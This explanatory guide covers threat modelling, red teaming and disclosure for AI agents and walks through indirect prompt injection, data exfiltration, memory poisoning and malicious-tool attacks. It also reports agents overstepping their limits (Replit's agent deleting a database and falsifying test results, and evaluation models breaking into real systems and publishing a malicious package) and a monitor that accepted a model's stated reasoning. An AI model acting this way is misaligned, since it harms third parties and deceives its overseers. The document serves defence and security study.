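# Threat modelling, red teaming and vulnerability disclosure for vendors of AI agents

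## How AI agents are built and how software flaws are normally handled

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little human involvement at each step. For example, a program that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and refunds the money is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains the refund policy is not. Because an agent has access to mailboxes, files or payment systems, a mistake or an attack has effects outside the conversation. National cyber security agencies now ask companies that sell agents to adopt practices already familiar to conventional software firms: identifying threats in advance, letting outsiders attack the product, accepting reports of flaws, fixing the flaws and telling customers. These practices were developed for ordinary programs, and how well they carry over to agents depends a good deal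 on how agents are built.

### The parts of an agent

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from ASD's ACSC (the Australian government's cyber security centre) and five other national agencies, lists an AI agent's parts as the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. *Trustworthy agents*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four layers: model, harness, tools and environment. The harness is the conventional software around the model. It assembles the text the model receives and runs the tools the model calls.

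Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer its support email, and a shopper writes that a lamp arrived broken. The harness builds a prompt containing the vendor's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the shop's refund rules, descriptions of the available tools, any notes in memory from earlier contacts, and the shopper's email. The model receives all of this as one sequence of short pieces of text called tokens and predicts what comes next, in this case a structured request to call the order-lookup tool. The model cannot open the order database itself, so the harness checks the request against any permissions someone has set and makes the call with the agent's credentials. The harness adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again, which produces a request for the refund tool. The harness then issues the refund, saves a note to memory, and runs the model a last time to write the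 reply, all of which can happen without anyone at the shop looking at it.

Outside text enters the prompt at several points (the email, the database result, the old notes), but ordinary code can block an action only after the model requests it and before the tool runs. Most of the attacks and repairs described below depend on this layout.

### Who can change what

Several companies are usually involved in building and running one agent. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes developers, deployers, suppliers of tools and harnesses, users, and third parties such as the merchants and websites an agent deals with. Four roles matter most for handling flaws, and one company may fill more than one of them.

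| Party | Can change | Usually cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training, the filters on its own service, which model versions stay available | The vendor's harness, the customer's permissions |
| Agent vendor | The standing instructions, the harness, the choice of model, the default permissions | The learned behaviour of a model it buys in |
| Integration supplier | The connector's code, the tool's description, the data it returns | What the agent does with that data |
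| Customer | Which systems and data the agent can reach, which actions need a person's approval | The model, the harness and, in a hosted product, the version that is running |

Customers who deploy an agent can apply several security controls without any access to the model. The Frontier Model Forum's list includes sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), giving the agent the least access it needs, watching for odd behaviour, and keeping audit logs.

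*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Many vendors therefore sell products whose central component they cannot retrain, and a weakness in one model family can affect products from companies that have no contact with each other. Customers have little public information to help them see this. The index found none for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries.

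### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types this text into the agent's input. CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weakness types, describes an attacker replacing the system prompt with malicious instructions written in ordinary language.

In the indirect form, the attacker needs no access to the agent and only has to leave text where the agent will read it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate whose CV includes a line, hidden from the recruiter, telling the system to approve it. An attacker could target the shop's agent in the same way through an email, an attached receipt or a product review.

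Security engineers have already dealt with a similar problem, SQL injection, which is partly why David C wrote the post. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a carelessly written program passes them to the database, which runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token in a sequence, and the shop's rules and the stranger's email are both part of that sequence.

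Developers try to add a separation between instructions and data. They train models to give instructions priority over text in the data that looks like an instruction, mark which parts of a prompt are data, and run detectors over incoming text. These measures make attacks harder, but David C thinks they may never prevent them entirely. The post says a language model is better compared to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but the post calls a language model an "inherently confusable" one. This is a judgement about where the technology is heading, and nobody has proved that a robust boundary is impossible, but vendors today have to plan without one.

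If an attacker may be able to steer the model, the worst case is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. David C passes on a rule, from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. The rule is attractive but awkward to apply, because the shop's agent would have only a stranger's powers while it reads a stranger's email, and a stranger cannot issue refunds, which is the job the shop bought the agent to do. If the agent is to keep that power, code outside the model has to restrict its use, for example by checking that the order exists and capping the amount.

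### Code flaws, permission flaws and model-level flaws

An ordinary code flaw in an agent is a bug in its conventional software. An NVIDIA post on AI vulnerabilities gives insecure session handling as an example. If the shop's harness mixes up two sessions, one shopper sees another's order. The model doesn't cause this error, and a programmer can find and correct the faulty lines.

In an integration or permission flaw, each piece may work as its maker intended while the connection between them allows too much access. ASD's ACSC describes an agent that sorts support tickets and fetches account details. Its owner adds a third-party scheduling component, gives it broad access at start-up and never reviews that access. An attacker who compromises the component can use the agent's cached permissions to reach account-management functions, then move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and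 refunds. Narrower permissions, checked at each request, would help, but retraining the model would not.

A model-level flaw lies in the model's learned behaviour rather than in a single line of code, so it can appear in every product built on that model. Evidence for such flaws comes from a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 leading models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports at least one successful attack against every model. Some families of attack worked across different tasks and models, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold.

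Some flaws involve both a model and the software built around it. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, includes a 2025 record for GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and discuss problems in posts called issues. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The susceptibility to injected text was presumably in the model, but the record lists affected versions and fixed releases (17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2), as it would for any other bug. This fits NVIDIA's view that vulnerability records should generally cover applications and frameworks, and that an application's design should contain the model's statistical tendencies. A working group of the body that runs the main catalogue holds a similar view. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group stressed that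 most issues arise in the applications of AI models and not in the models themselves. That may well be true of the number of issues, but it gives less guidance on a weakness that appears in forty applications at once.

### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability, incident

People who report problems in AI systems come from different professions and use terms such as "flaw", "incident" and "vulnerability" differently. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting form, uses "flaw" as the broadest term. It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of a written or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before anyone has been hurt. An incident is a real-world event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, while a hazard is a set of conditions that may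 lead to an incident. The paper gives "vulnerability" the same definition as "hazard", explaining that safety engineers use "hazard" and security professionals use "vulnerability".

The software industry's definition is narrower. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. This definition is more useful to vendors because it determines which reports enter the process described next. If the shop's agent sometimes refunds the wrong order by itself, that is a flaw, and a safety engineer would call the conditions behind it a hazard. If a stranger can deliberately cause the wrong refund, that is a vulnerability. Either way, it becomes an incident once the money has been paid out.

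### The usual cycle from report to patch

Conventional software has an established process for getting flaws fixed, usually called coordinated disclosure. The finder privately tells those who can fix the problem, and publication follows on an agreed schedule. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written by CISA, the US cyber security agency, with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, sets out the current version of this process.

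Handling a software flaw normally begins with a report. The vendor publishes a policy stating where to send reports, what testing it allows and what a report should contain. It also offers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith research. CISA suggests engaging with the researcher within a set time, such as two to three business days, and keeping these reports out of the customer-support queue, where staff may overlook them or leak them by accident.

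The next step is triage, in which staff work out whether the problem is real and whom it endangers. They should not assume that customers have followed the hardening advice. Participants at a July forum of the CVE Program (2026) described a sharp rise in workload as AI tools turn up more findings, many of them duplicates or false alarms.

The vendor then scores the severity, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In the current version, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high and scores of 9.0 or above as critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US standards institute NIST, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The base score reflects a vulnerability's innate characteristics, and separate metrics adjust it for a particular organisation. For agents, the base score and the actual risk can differ widely, since the same injection is a nuisance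 in an agent that can only read a product catalogue and serious in one that can pay out money. The vendor's own score also matters more than it used to. After submissions to its National Vulnerability Database rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST (2026) announced in April that the database would no longer add details to every entry, or routinely add a second score where the submitter had supplied one.

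The report stays under embargo while developers write the fix. The vendor should share the fix with the researcher, who can check that it works, and should search the product for other flaws of the same class. A longer embargo is not obviously safer. CISA notes that attackers may find the same flaw independently, and that a leak becomes more likely as more parties know about the flaw.

Then the flaw gets a name. A CVE identifier (the letters stand for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue number that lets everyone be sure they are discussing the same problem. Several hundred organisations would otherwise each use their own label. CVE Numbering Authorities, many of them software vendors, issue the numbers, and the rules of the CVE Program settle most of the practical questions:

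- The authority with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor itself, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that authority declines or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether a vulnerability exists and can direct another authority to assign one.
- Flaws that developers can fix independently should get separate numbers. Products that are vulnerable because they share the same code share one number.
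- The record must name at least one product as affected or possibly affected, and should name the fixed versions.
- An authority may not decide solely on the type of technology, and the rule mentions artificial intelligence by name.

A CVE number can exist before the public learns anything about the flaw. *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the CVE programme's podcast We Speak CVE, describes the three states of a record: reserved, published and rejected.

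The vendor publishes an advisory with the record, giving public notice of the vulnerability, its severity and the remedy. CISA wants the advisory on a web page that requires no login, and in a machine-readable format. It also warns against silent fixes, where a vendor repairs a flaw and leaves it out of the release notes, because customers are far less likely to install an update when they don't know it matters. On the customer's side, a scanner compares the software versions on the customer's machines with those in the record and flags the matches, and an administrator then installs the update. Ray Carney of the security firm Tenable pointed out at the CVE Program's forum that administrators can't tell from the CVE number what to fix first. To decide that, they need to know who is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach it.

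### Where agents strain the cycle

All this works because conventional software mostly stays the same until someone updates it. Version 17.6.4 of a program is the same on every machine that runs it, and one organisation maintains it. A bug in that version appears whenever someone repeats the steps that trigger it, and version 17.6.5 removes it.

The assumption that software has fixed versions is the first to fail for AI agents. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a reported flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and even where the user was. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Most of the reporting systems in their survey collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text. An agent adds its own instructions,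 tools and memory to the model, and a vendor can edit the instructions without changing the product's version number.

It is also unclear who owns a flaw that affects several products. If an attack works on several models, the finder has to report it to each developer separately, because Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not pass reports on by default. The CVE Program's numbering rules were written for shared code, and it is not clear that a shared model counts as shared code. The program has a related rule for products that rely on another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own number. If there is no secure way, a single number covers them all. Specialists disagree about how this rule would apply to a language model, because they disagree about whether careful design around a confusable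 model is enough to make its use secure.

Flaws in AI agents are also harder to reproduce than flaws in ordinary software. ASD's ACSC notes that an agent may respond differently to prompts that appear identical, because of randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding context or changes in the environment. If an attack works one time in twenty and the attempts are independent, a triage team that tries it ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of seeing only failures and wrongly closing the report. The team would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once. For the same reason, a few failed attacks after a repair are weak evidence that the repair worked.

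Often the customer has no patch to install. Many agents run on the vendor's servers, so when the vendor fixes a flaw, every customer gets the fix, whether or not they notice. The CVE Program has a tag, "exclusively-hosted-service", for records in which every known affected product is hosted this way, but a scanner on the customer's own machines has nothing to compare with such a record. Other fixes are ones only the customer can make. If the shop's agent needs a lower refund limit or a narrower permission on the order database, the vendor can recommend the change in an advisory, but someone at the shop has to make it.

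## Building a threat model for an agent that uses tools

A threat model is a written account of what a company wants to protect, who might attack it, by which routes, and what the company does about each route. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to agent threats from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), uses four questions from an earlier manifesto on threat modelling: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did enough.

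STRIDE, one of the older formal methods for threat modelling, sorts threats into six kinds, including spoofing and tampering. OWASP considers it too rooted in traditional software to cover agents without additions, and points to MAESTRO, an extension that examines an agent layer by layer. OWASP itself follows neither method, partly because a heavy methodology can put newcomers off. For a small agent, such as one that answers a lamp shop's support email, a list of tools and a grid are enough.

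The vendor and the customer each need a threat model, because each knows things the other doesn't. For example, the vendor knows how the harness checks a tool call, but only the customer knows that its suppliers can write to the folder the agent reads.

### Assets, tools and authority

The shop starts by listing what it could lose: its customers' names and addresses, the money the refund tool can pay out, the accuracy of its order records, and its reputation as an email sender. Then it lists the tools, noting what each one can read, what it can change and whether anyone can undo the change. The list should describe each tool as it is configured. If the order-lookup tool can run any query on the database, the entry should record that, even if the tool's name sounds harmless.

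A threat model needs to cover combinations of tools as well as each tool on its own. OWASP warns that an agent can chain tools in ways that get around the limits on each, for example by fetching sensitive data with one tool and putting it in a reply that an outsider will read.

The shop records next to each tool whose authority a call uses. The agent might act through its own service account, through an employee's login, or with only the rights of the shopper who wrote in. A team can use this column to spot a confused deputy, because it shows which calls use more authority than the person behind the request has. In OWASP's example, an attacker who cannot query a database directly gets the agent to run the query.

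Credentials can also end up where nobody meant to put them. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a programming assistant that holds a powerful access token for GitHub, the code-hosting service. While handing over a task, the assistant leaks the token to a second agent that should have had few privileges. An attacker's request then makes the second agent use the token to delete a private repository or make it public. A list of each agent's intended permissions would not have shown this access, so the vendor should record which credentials an agent can actually reach when a tool call runs.

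The usual remedy is to give the agent the least privilege it needs and to check, outside the model, whether the person making a request is allowed to have what they ask for. In the shop, the harness could pass the shopper's verified identity to the database, which would return only that shopper's orders, whatever query the model sent. The address on an email is easy to forge, so the shopper's identity would have to be verified by a login or something similar.

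This remedy fails when the agent is legitimately acting for someone with a lot of access. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, used instructions hidden in an email. In the variant Sotiropoulos describes, an employee asks for a summary of an email thread, and the agent instead gathers earlier messages and attachments and sends them outside the company. Copilot leaked the data using the victim's permissions, so checking whether the user was allowed to read those messages would not have stopped it. To catch such an attack, the shop also needs to know whose text the agent was reading at the time.

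### Twelve routes through the shop's agent

The shop now marks every place where untrusted content enters. A useful test is whether anyone outside the company could have written any part of the content. By that test, the shop marks incoming mail, the courier and manufacturer web pages that the agent consults, and the shared folder where suppliers leave forms. A file that an employee saved to the folder still counts as untrusted if a supplier wrote it.

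The agent can take four sensitive actions: send mail to outsiders, issue refunds, change records and write to its own memory. All the text the model receives ends up in the same prompt, so the shop has to assume that any source can trigger any action. Three sources and four actions make twelve routes, and the shop writes down a plausible harm for each.

| Source | Mail to outsiders | Refunds | Record changes | Memory writes |
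|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail | Another customer's details go to the writer | The shop pays a refund it doesn't owe | The delivery address on someone else's order changes | A false refund rule is there for later sessions |
| Web pages | Order details go to an address given on the page | The shop refunds a parcel that the page falsely reports lost | Orders in transit show as returned | A false courier policy is there for later sessions |
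| Shared files | Customers receive a fraudulent payment link | The shop refunds a whole batch of orders | False supplier details replace the real ones | A false returns address is there for later sessions |
| Treatment | A person approves | A person approves | Limits in code, then testing | Blocked |

It is easy to leave a heading out of the grid, which then misses every route that involves it. Reading a web page can send data out, even though it looks like pure input, because the agent has to request the page and the request can carry data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that a tool can pass stolen information to an attacker by calling another service, loading an image or offering the user a link to click. In one of OWASP's examples, the attacker has an office assistant search for sensitive information and send it out in a meeting invitation. The shop's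 list of actions leaves out page-reading only because its harness opens a fixed list of exact addresses. If the agent could open any address, the grid would need a fifth column and would have fifteen routes.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Some combinations of abilities are dangerous enough that a team can reject them before working through the grid. Willison's rule is that an agent should not combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that gets the agent to collect private data and send it to the attacker.

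Willison's post supports the rule by naming more than a dozen products in which researchers had reported the problem since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack, Microsoft Copilot and an app for Claude. Vendors fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave, while the model remained as likely as before to follow malicious instructions. This is decent evidence that removing one of the three ingredients works.

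This approach works less well once customers assemble their own agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, encourages people to combine tools from different suppliers, so no single vendor can see the whole combination. Even a single integration can combine dangerous capabilities. GitHub's MCP server could read public posts that anyone might have written, reach private code, and publish proposed changes where an outsider could see them. Willison doubts that filters can solve the problem, because an attacker who keeps trying can still get past a product that stops 95% of attacks.

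Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* builds on Willison's idea. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. In the shop, a session that reads a stranger's email and can alter order records, but can't send anything out, is acceptable under Willison's rule because no data leaves. It breaks Meta's rule because altering records counts as changing state, which gives the session all three properties.

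Meta's version is therefore better suited to agents that handle money and records, though it misses some attacks. An agent that reads public reviews and edits the shop's public price list has only two of the properties, yet an attacker could still make it price every lamp at a penny. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and a team that satisfies it still has to deal with the remaining risks.

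The phrase "within a session" suggests splitting the job between two sessions. One could read the email without access to customer data and fill in a form with an order number and a complaint type chosen from a list. The other could act on the form, with access to the records but not the email. The split fails if the form has a free-text field, which can carry injected instructions, or if the sessions share memory, since a note saved in one can then be read in the other.

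### Choosing a treatment for each route

For each route, the shop can remove the action, restrict it in code, require a person's approval, test how well the remaining defences hold, or accept the risk and record who accepted it. It bases the choice on the action, because it controls what its tools can do but not what strangers write.

Blocking memory writes removes three of the twelve routes. OWASP describes an attack similar to the one the shop fears, in which someone plants incorrect refund policies in a memory that several customer-service agents share, and the other agents keep applying them. Memory is also an additional untrusted source, because anything an attacker gets into it will appear in later prompts. The shop loses some convenience, but the order database already holds most of what the agent needs to remember. The shop should also delete the notes the agent has already saved,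 because blocking new writes doesn't remove them.

Human approval covers six more routes, those that end in outgoing mail or a refund. The harness holds the draft or payment until an employee accepts it. Unlike the block on memory, this leaves the routes open, but an attacker must also get past a person. OWASP lists two ways to do that: wearing reviewers down with too many decisions, and exploiting people's trust in an agent. For example, an attacker could make an AI office assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, so that an employee pays the wrong account.

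If the shop sends 300 replies a day and each takes 20 seconds to check, a reviewer spends 100 minutes a day approving messages that are nearly all fine, and probably won't read the last fifty as carefully as the first. OWASP suggests automating low-risk approvals and reserving human review for high-impact ones. This would reduce the reviewer's workload, but each exemption reopens part of an attack route.

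The agent's explanation can also mislead the reviewer. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, a poisoned memory entry influences an assistant's policy check on a supplier payment. The assistant reports that the payment is safe because it has checked the policy requirements, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment. The shop's approval screen should therefore show the order, the amount and the recipient as the harness reads them from the database, with the model's explanation kept separate or left out.

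Three routes remain, because text planted in mail, web pages or shared files can still lead the agent to change records. The agent needs to change records to be useful, and it does so too often for a person to approve each change. Code can narrow these routes by limiting the agent to certain fields on the order under discussion, and it can keep the old values so that staff can restore them. The shop has to test whether an attacker can still do damage within those limits. The threat model gives the testers three places to plant text and a specific harm to attempt from each. They should try these three routes first, then the approval screen.

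### Harm without an attacker

Every route in the grid begins with text from an outsider, so the grid leaves out whatever the agent might do wrong by itself. OWASP's list includes a threat called misaligned and deceptive behaviours, which its main table describes as arising "without direct malicious input". (A later passage in the same guide brings attackers back into the definition, so a reader who wants the no-attacker case should use the table.)

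In the guide's best-known example, a programming agent from the software company Replit invented a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results that hid the failure. OWASP attributes the incident to poor separation between test and production systems, tools running without a sandbox, and instructions that nobody validated before the agent ran them. None of these causes involves an attacker, and an engineer could have found all of them in advance by asking what the agent could delete.

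A mistake by one agent can get worse when several agents work together. In OWASP's example, an agent misreads a suspicious financial transaction as legitimate, and the error passes through an automated process in which each agent relies on the verdict of the one before.

The shop can deal with this by adding a row to its grid with "nobody" as the source. The agent might refund the wrong order, send a reply to the wrong customer or misread a complaint and cancel a purchase. A filter that looks for injected instructions won't prevent any of these. Approval, refund limits and the ability to restore old records all help, because they apply to the action regardless of why the agent requested it. If the shop can set up only a few controls, this is a strong reason to apply them to actions.

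A related principle is "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than least privilege. For example, the shop's agent may need permission to issue refunds but not the autonomy to decide when to issue them.

### What the public catalogues add

A small company won't think of every attack route, but three public catalogues can help it find the ones it missed. Two come from OWASP and the third from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation.

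The OWASP guide is the most useful of them at the start. It lists 17 threats and groups most of them under six questions: whether the agent plans its own steps, relies on stored memory, acts through tools, depends on authentication, needs human involvement, or works with other agents. The shop's agent works alone, so the shop can skip the threats under the last question. Each remaining threat comes with attack scenarios and suggested controls, which are general but make a decent checklist.

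OWASP's shorter list is for setting priorities and for talking to people who won't read a 47-page guide. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced the list in December 2025 and linked its entries to incidents. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines each risk in one line. The risks include goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, memory poisoning, cascading failures and rogue agents.

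The announcement says the risks are not theoretical, but it names an incident or a published attack for only six of the ten. It gives none for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust. Its example of agents turning legitimate tools to destructive ends, Amazon's Q programming assistant, is also weaker than it looks. According to the longer OWASP guide, an attacker did get a destructive instruction into a published version of Q, but the instruction failed to run as intended.

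MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a database of attack techniques, organised under 16 attacker aims, or "tactics", that range from reconnaissance through stealing credentials to causing damage. It helps a team think through an attack in order, whereas the OWASP lists mostly name what can go wrong. For instance, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists techniques for discovering an agent's tool definitions and for sending data out through its tools. An attacker may therefore begin by compiling the same inventory that the shop did.

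ATLAS also labels each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, depending on how far it has moved from the laboratory into real use. MITRE rates data destruction through an agent's tools as realized. Planting bad data in a source that an agent's tool reads, which is close to the shop's shared-folder problem, was rated only feasible in July 2026. These labels can help a team decide what to test first, but a low rating is a poor reason to ignore a route, because a technique stays "feasible" until someone discovers that it has been used.

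The twelve routes in the shop's grid are complete only if the shop trusts everyone who supplies its tools. In ATLAS, MITRE distinguishes bad data retrieved by a legitimate tool from a tool that is itself malicious. The harness puts tool descriptions into the prompt, so a poisoned description can influence the agent even if the agent never calls that tool. A malicious tool may not even need to mislead the model. MITRE gives the example of an email tool that sends the requested message and silently copies it to the attacker. This would defeat the shop's approval step, because the employee would see nothing wrong with the email.

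The catalogues overlap heavily, as four events at the shop show.

| Event at the shop | OWASP guide | OWASP Top 10 | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes the agent send out customer data | Goal manipulation, tool misuse | Agent goal hijack, tool misuse | Indirect prompt injection, exfiltration through a tool |
| A false refund rule enters memory | Memory poisoning | Memory and context poisoning | Agent context poisoning |
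| A connector turns malicious after an update | Supply chain compromise | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain "rug pull", tool poisoning |
| The agent deletes records unprompted | Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | Rogue agents | No natural place, because each tactic describes an adversary's aim |

The risk labels are not fully settled. The OWASP guide lists the Replit incident under supply chain attacks, while the Top 10 announcement uses it as an example of rogue agents. The shop gains little by arguing over which label is right, so it should number its risks using one catalogue and check the others for any it missed.

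MITRE has also used ATLAS to look for steps that many attacks share. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, reports that a team mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, and identified the "chokepoint" techniques the attackers relied on. The shop has a similar shared step in the harness's check. All twelve routes pass through it before a tool runs, so it deserves the most careful engineering.

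None of this shows that a threat model will contain the flaw an attacker eventually uses. OWASP's contributors chose their entries partly in response to known incidents, so we would expect the list to match those incidents well. A fair test would compare what attackers did after release with threat models that teams had written and dated beforehand.

### A simulation connected to the internet

A threat model also depends on the team's assumptions, and a wrong one can leave a whole column of the grid empty. Anthropic documented such a case in 2026. Before releasing a model, the company tests its hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Under that assumption, the models could not reach or harm any real system.

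The machines were in fact online, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments Anthropic was using. Anthropic began checking only after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents.

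In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated target, found the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store most Python programmers install software from. The package was available for about an hour, 15 real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. In the last, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic had reached two of the victims by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

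Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic's July account names ordinary checks that could have caught the error, including validating every path to the internet before the tests began and watching the logs as they ran. An engineer could have disproved the assumption within seconds by trying to open an outside website from inside the environment. Each company probably thought the other had dealt with this, which is a risk whenever a vendor, an integration supplier and a customer share one system.

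Another assumption was that the models had believed what they were told. Because they apparently had, Anthropic judged in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that judgement in September, adding that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Researchers had re-run the models from points within the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's original decision to stop may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most of the re-runs. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

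Both accounts can be right. Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and that the models should have behaved better once isolation failed. A threat model should therefore never list "the model will notice and stop" as the only control on a route. A second model is not always a sound backup either. One of the monitors that Anthropic tried on the transcripts missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's stated reasoning that the environment was simulated.

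Isolation would not have helped in every case that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the company's four incidents from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access. Where access is intentional, the threat model has to specify what the agent may interact with. None of the prompts in the four incidents specified this, and Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

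The incidents are also a small piece of evidence on how much threat modelling can foresee. Anthropic had strong security staff and every reason to be careful, yet it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. One company's oversight can't establish how often threat models miss what matters, but it does suggest writing assumptions down and testing each one. The shop's list would be short:

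- The web tool opens only the listed addresses. Someone asks the live agent to open another and checks the network log.
- The agent can't write to memory. Someone asks it to save a note, then looks in the store.
- No refund goes out without approval. Someone sends the refund request straight to the harness, bypassing the model.
- Only suppliers and staff can write to the shared folder. Someone reads the folder's actual permissions.

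### When to revise the threat model

A threat model describes one configuration, and an agent's configuration is easy to change. The model must be revised whenever the agent gets a new tool. One more sensitive action adds three routes to the shop's grid, and one more untrusted source adds four to the original grid. A tool that adds both, such as a chat connector that reads strangers' messages and posts replies, raises the total from twelve routes to twenty.

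Wider permissions are easier to overlook because they don't add rows or columns to the grid. If the shop raises its refund limit from £50 to £500, or lets the lookup tool search all customers, the routes stay the same but can lead to much more harm. Treatments chosen for the old permissions may no longer make sense.

A new model can invalidate earlier test results even if the tools and permissions stay the same. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. A customer can't count on every new model being an improvement. The shop should repeat its tests on the three ungated routes whenever the vendor changes the model, so the vendor needs to announce each change.

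The platform can enforce some of this. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a deployed agent can't add a tool or rewrite its own logic until someone republishes it, which gives the team an occasion to reopen the threat model. Threat catalogues change as well. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one phase of work, and ATLAS now has monthly releases. Vendors should probably read every release, because their small customers won't.

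Updates to existing tools also belong on the list of triggers. In what MITRE calls a rug pull, a supplier publishes a harmless component, waits for people to adopt it and then releases a malicious version. The supplier exploits customers' tendency to examine a component most closely before they first install it. Removing the component from a public store may not end the problem, because installed copies can keep behaving maliciously.

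## Independent red teaming of agents and their integrations

Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, with permission, to test whether the controls in its threat model hold. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. A vendor's own staff can red team an agent, but they tend to share the assumptions of the colleagues who built it, so outsiders are more likely to try something the threat model left out.

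### How an engagement runs

The threat model provides the first draft of the scope. At the lamp shop, this covers the three routes to record changes and the approval screen. For each route, the vendor and the testers agree where the attacker's text enters and what counts as success, such as a supplier's file changing the delivery address on a stranger's order. Without a definition of success, the testers may report only rude replies, or the vendor may dismiss a real leak as unimportant. Testers also need some time for attacks that nobody listed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) lists several places to look, including permission escalation, flaws in how an agent's steps fit together, memory manipulation and supply chain weaknesses.

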